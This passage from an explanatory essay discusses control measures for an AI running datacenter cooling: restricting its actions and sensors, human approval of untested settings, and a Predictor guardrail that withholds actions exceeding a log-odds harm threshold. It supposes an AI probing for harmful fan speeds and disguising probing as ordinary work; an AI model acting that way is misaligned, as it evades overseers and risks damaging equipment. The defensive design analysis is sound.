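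Designers can get part of the same benefit by making the AI's controls and sensors coarser. If the AI can choose only fan speeds of 30, 50 and 75 per cent, and technicians know that all three are harmless, it can't hold the fans at the bad speed even if it has identified it. Blocking these exploits this way doesn't depend on any of the five premises. The extra power needed depends on how the AI uses its limited choices. A fan's power use rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so if the servers need 55 per cent, running at 75 per cent uses about 2.5 times as much power. Alternating between 50 and 75 per cent uses only about 11 per cent more, but the fans then keep passing through untested speeds.

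Removing sensors may hurt performance less. Luo and colleagues used only 50 of the 176 available measurements, and careful selection improved their model. Withholding the disk error counts might therefore do little harm to cooling, although the AI could no longer help protect the disks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests similar restrictions on AI agents in general, including a narrower range of actions and shorter planning horizons.

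Requiring human approval for each experiment the AI proposes preserves more of the AI's usefulness. The operators could avoid having to recognise experiments by requiring approval for any setting that nobody has used before. That rule would apply even if probing looked like ordinary work, and it would not depend on an alarm arriving in time. But approval takes time, and an agent that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Luo and colleagues' customers expected the agent to match the old controller within a few weeks, which would be difficult if each new setting had to wait for an engineer. Approving new settings also would not prevent harmful effects at settings already in use.

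Scientist AI, the main proposal in Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper, is a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. It could design experiments for people to carry out, or check actions that another AI proposes. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how the checking would work. A Predictor estimates the probability of harm if an action goes ahead and if it doesn't, and the system compares the two on a logarithmic scale:

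ln[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)] > *α*.

Here *p*₁ is the probability of harm with the action, *p*₀ is the probability without it, and *α* is a threshold. If the difference exceeds the threshold, the system withholds its answer, which can trigger a fallback. For example, if a fan schedule raises the chance of disk failure from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the difference is 2.3, so with a threshold of 1 the system would withhold the schedule.

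Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its predictions, which is meant to keep it from acquiring a preference about what happens. Using the Predictor as a guardrail would make all five premises unnecessary, because it judges an action's consequences whether or not the AI is probing. But Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by missing data from their safety argument. For example, the Predictor couldn't identify the bad fan speed for a rack that nobody had measured.

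The 2026 paper also specifies requirements for preparing the training data but does not give a finished method. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that still needs independent verification and operational controls. In the cooling plant, a separate controller would still have to run the fans.
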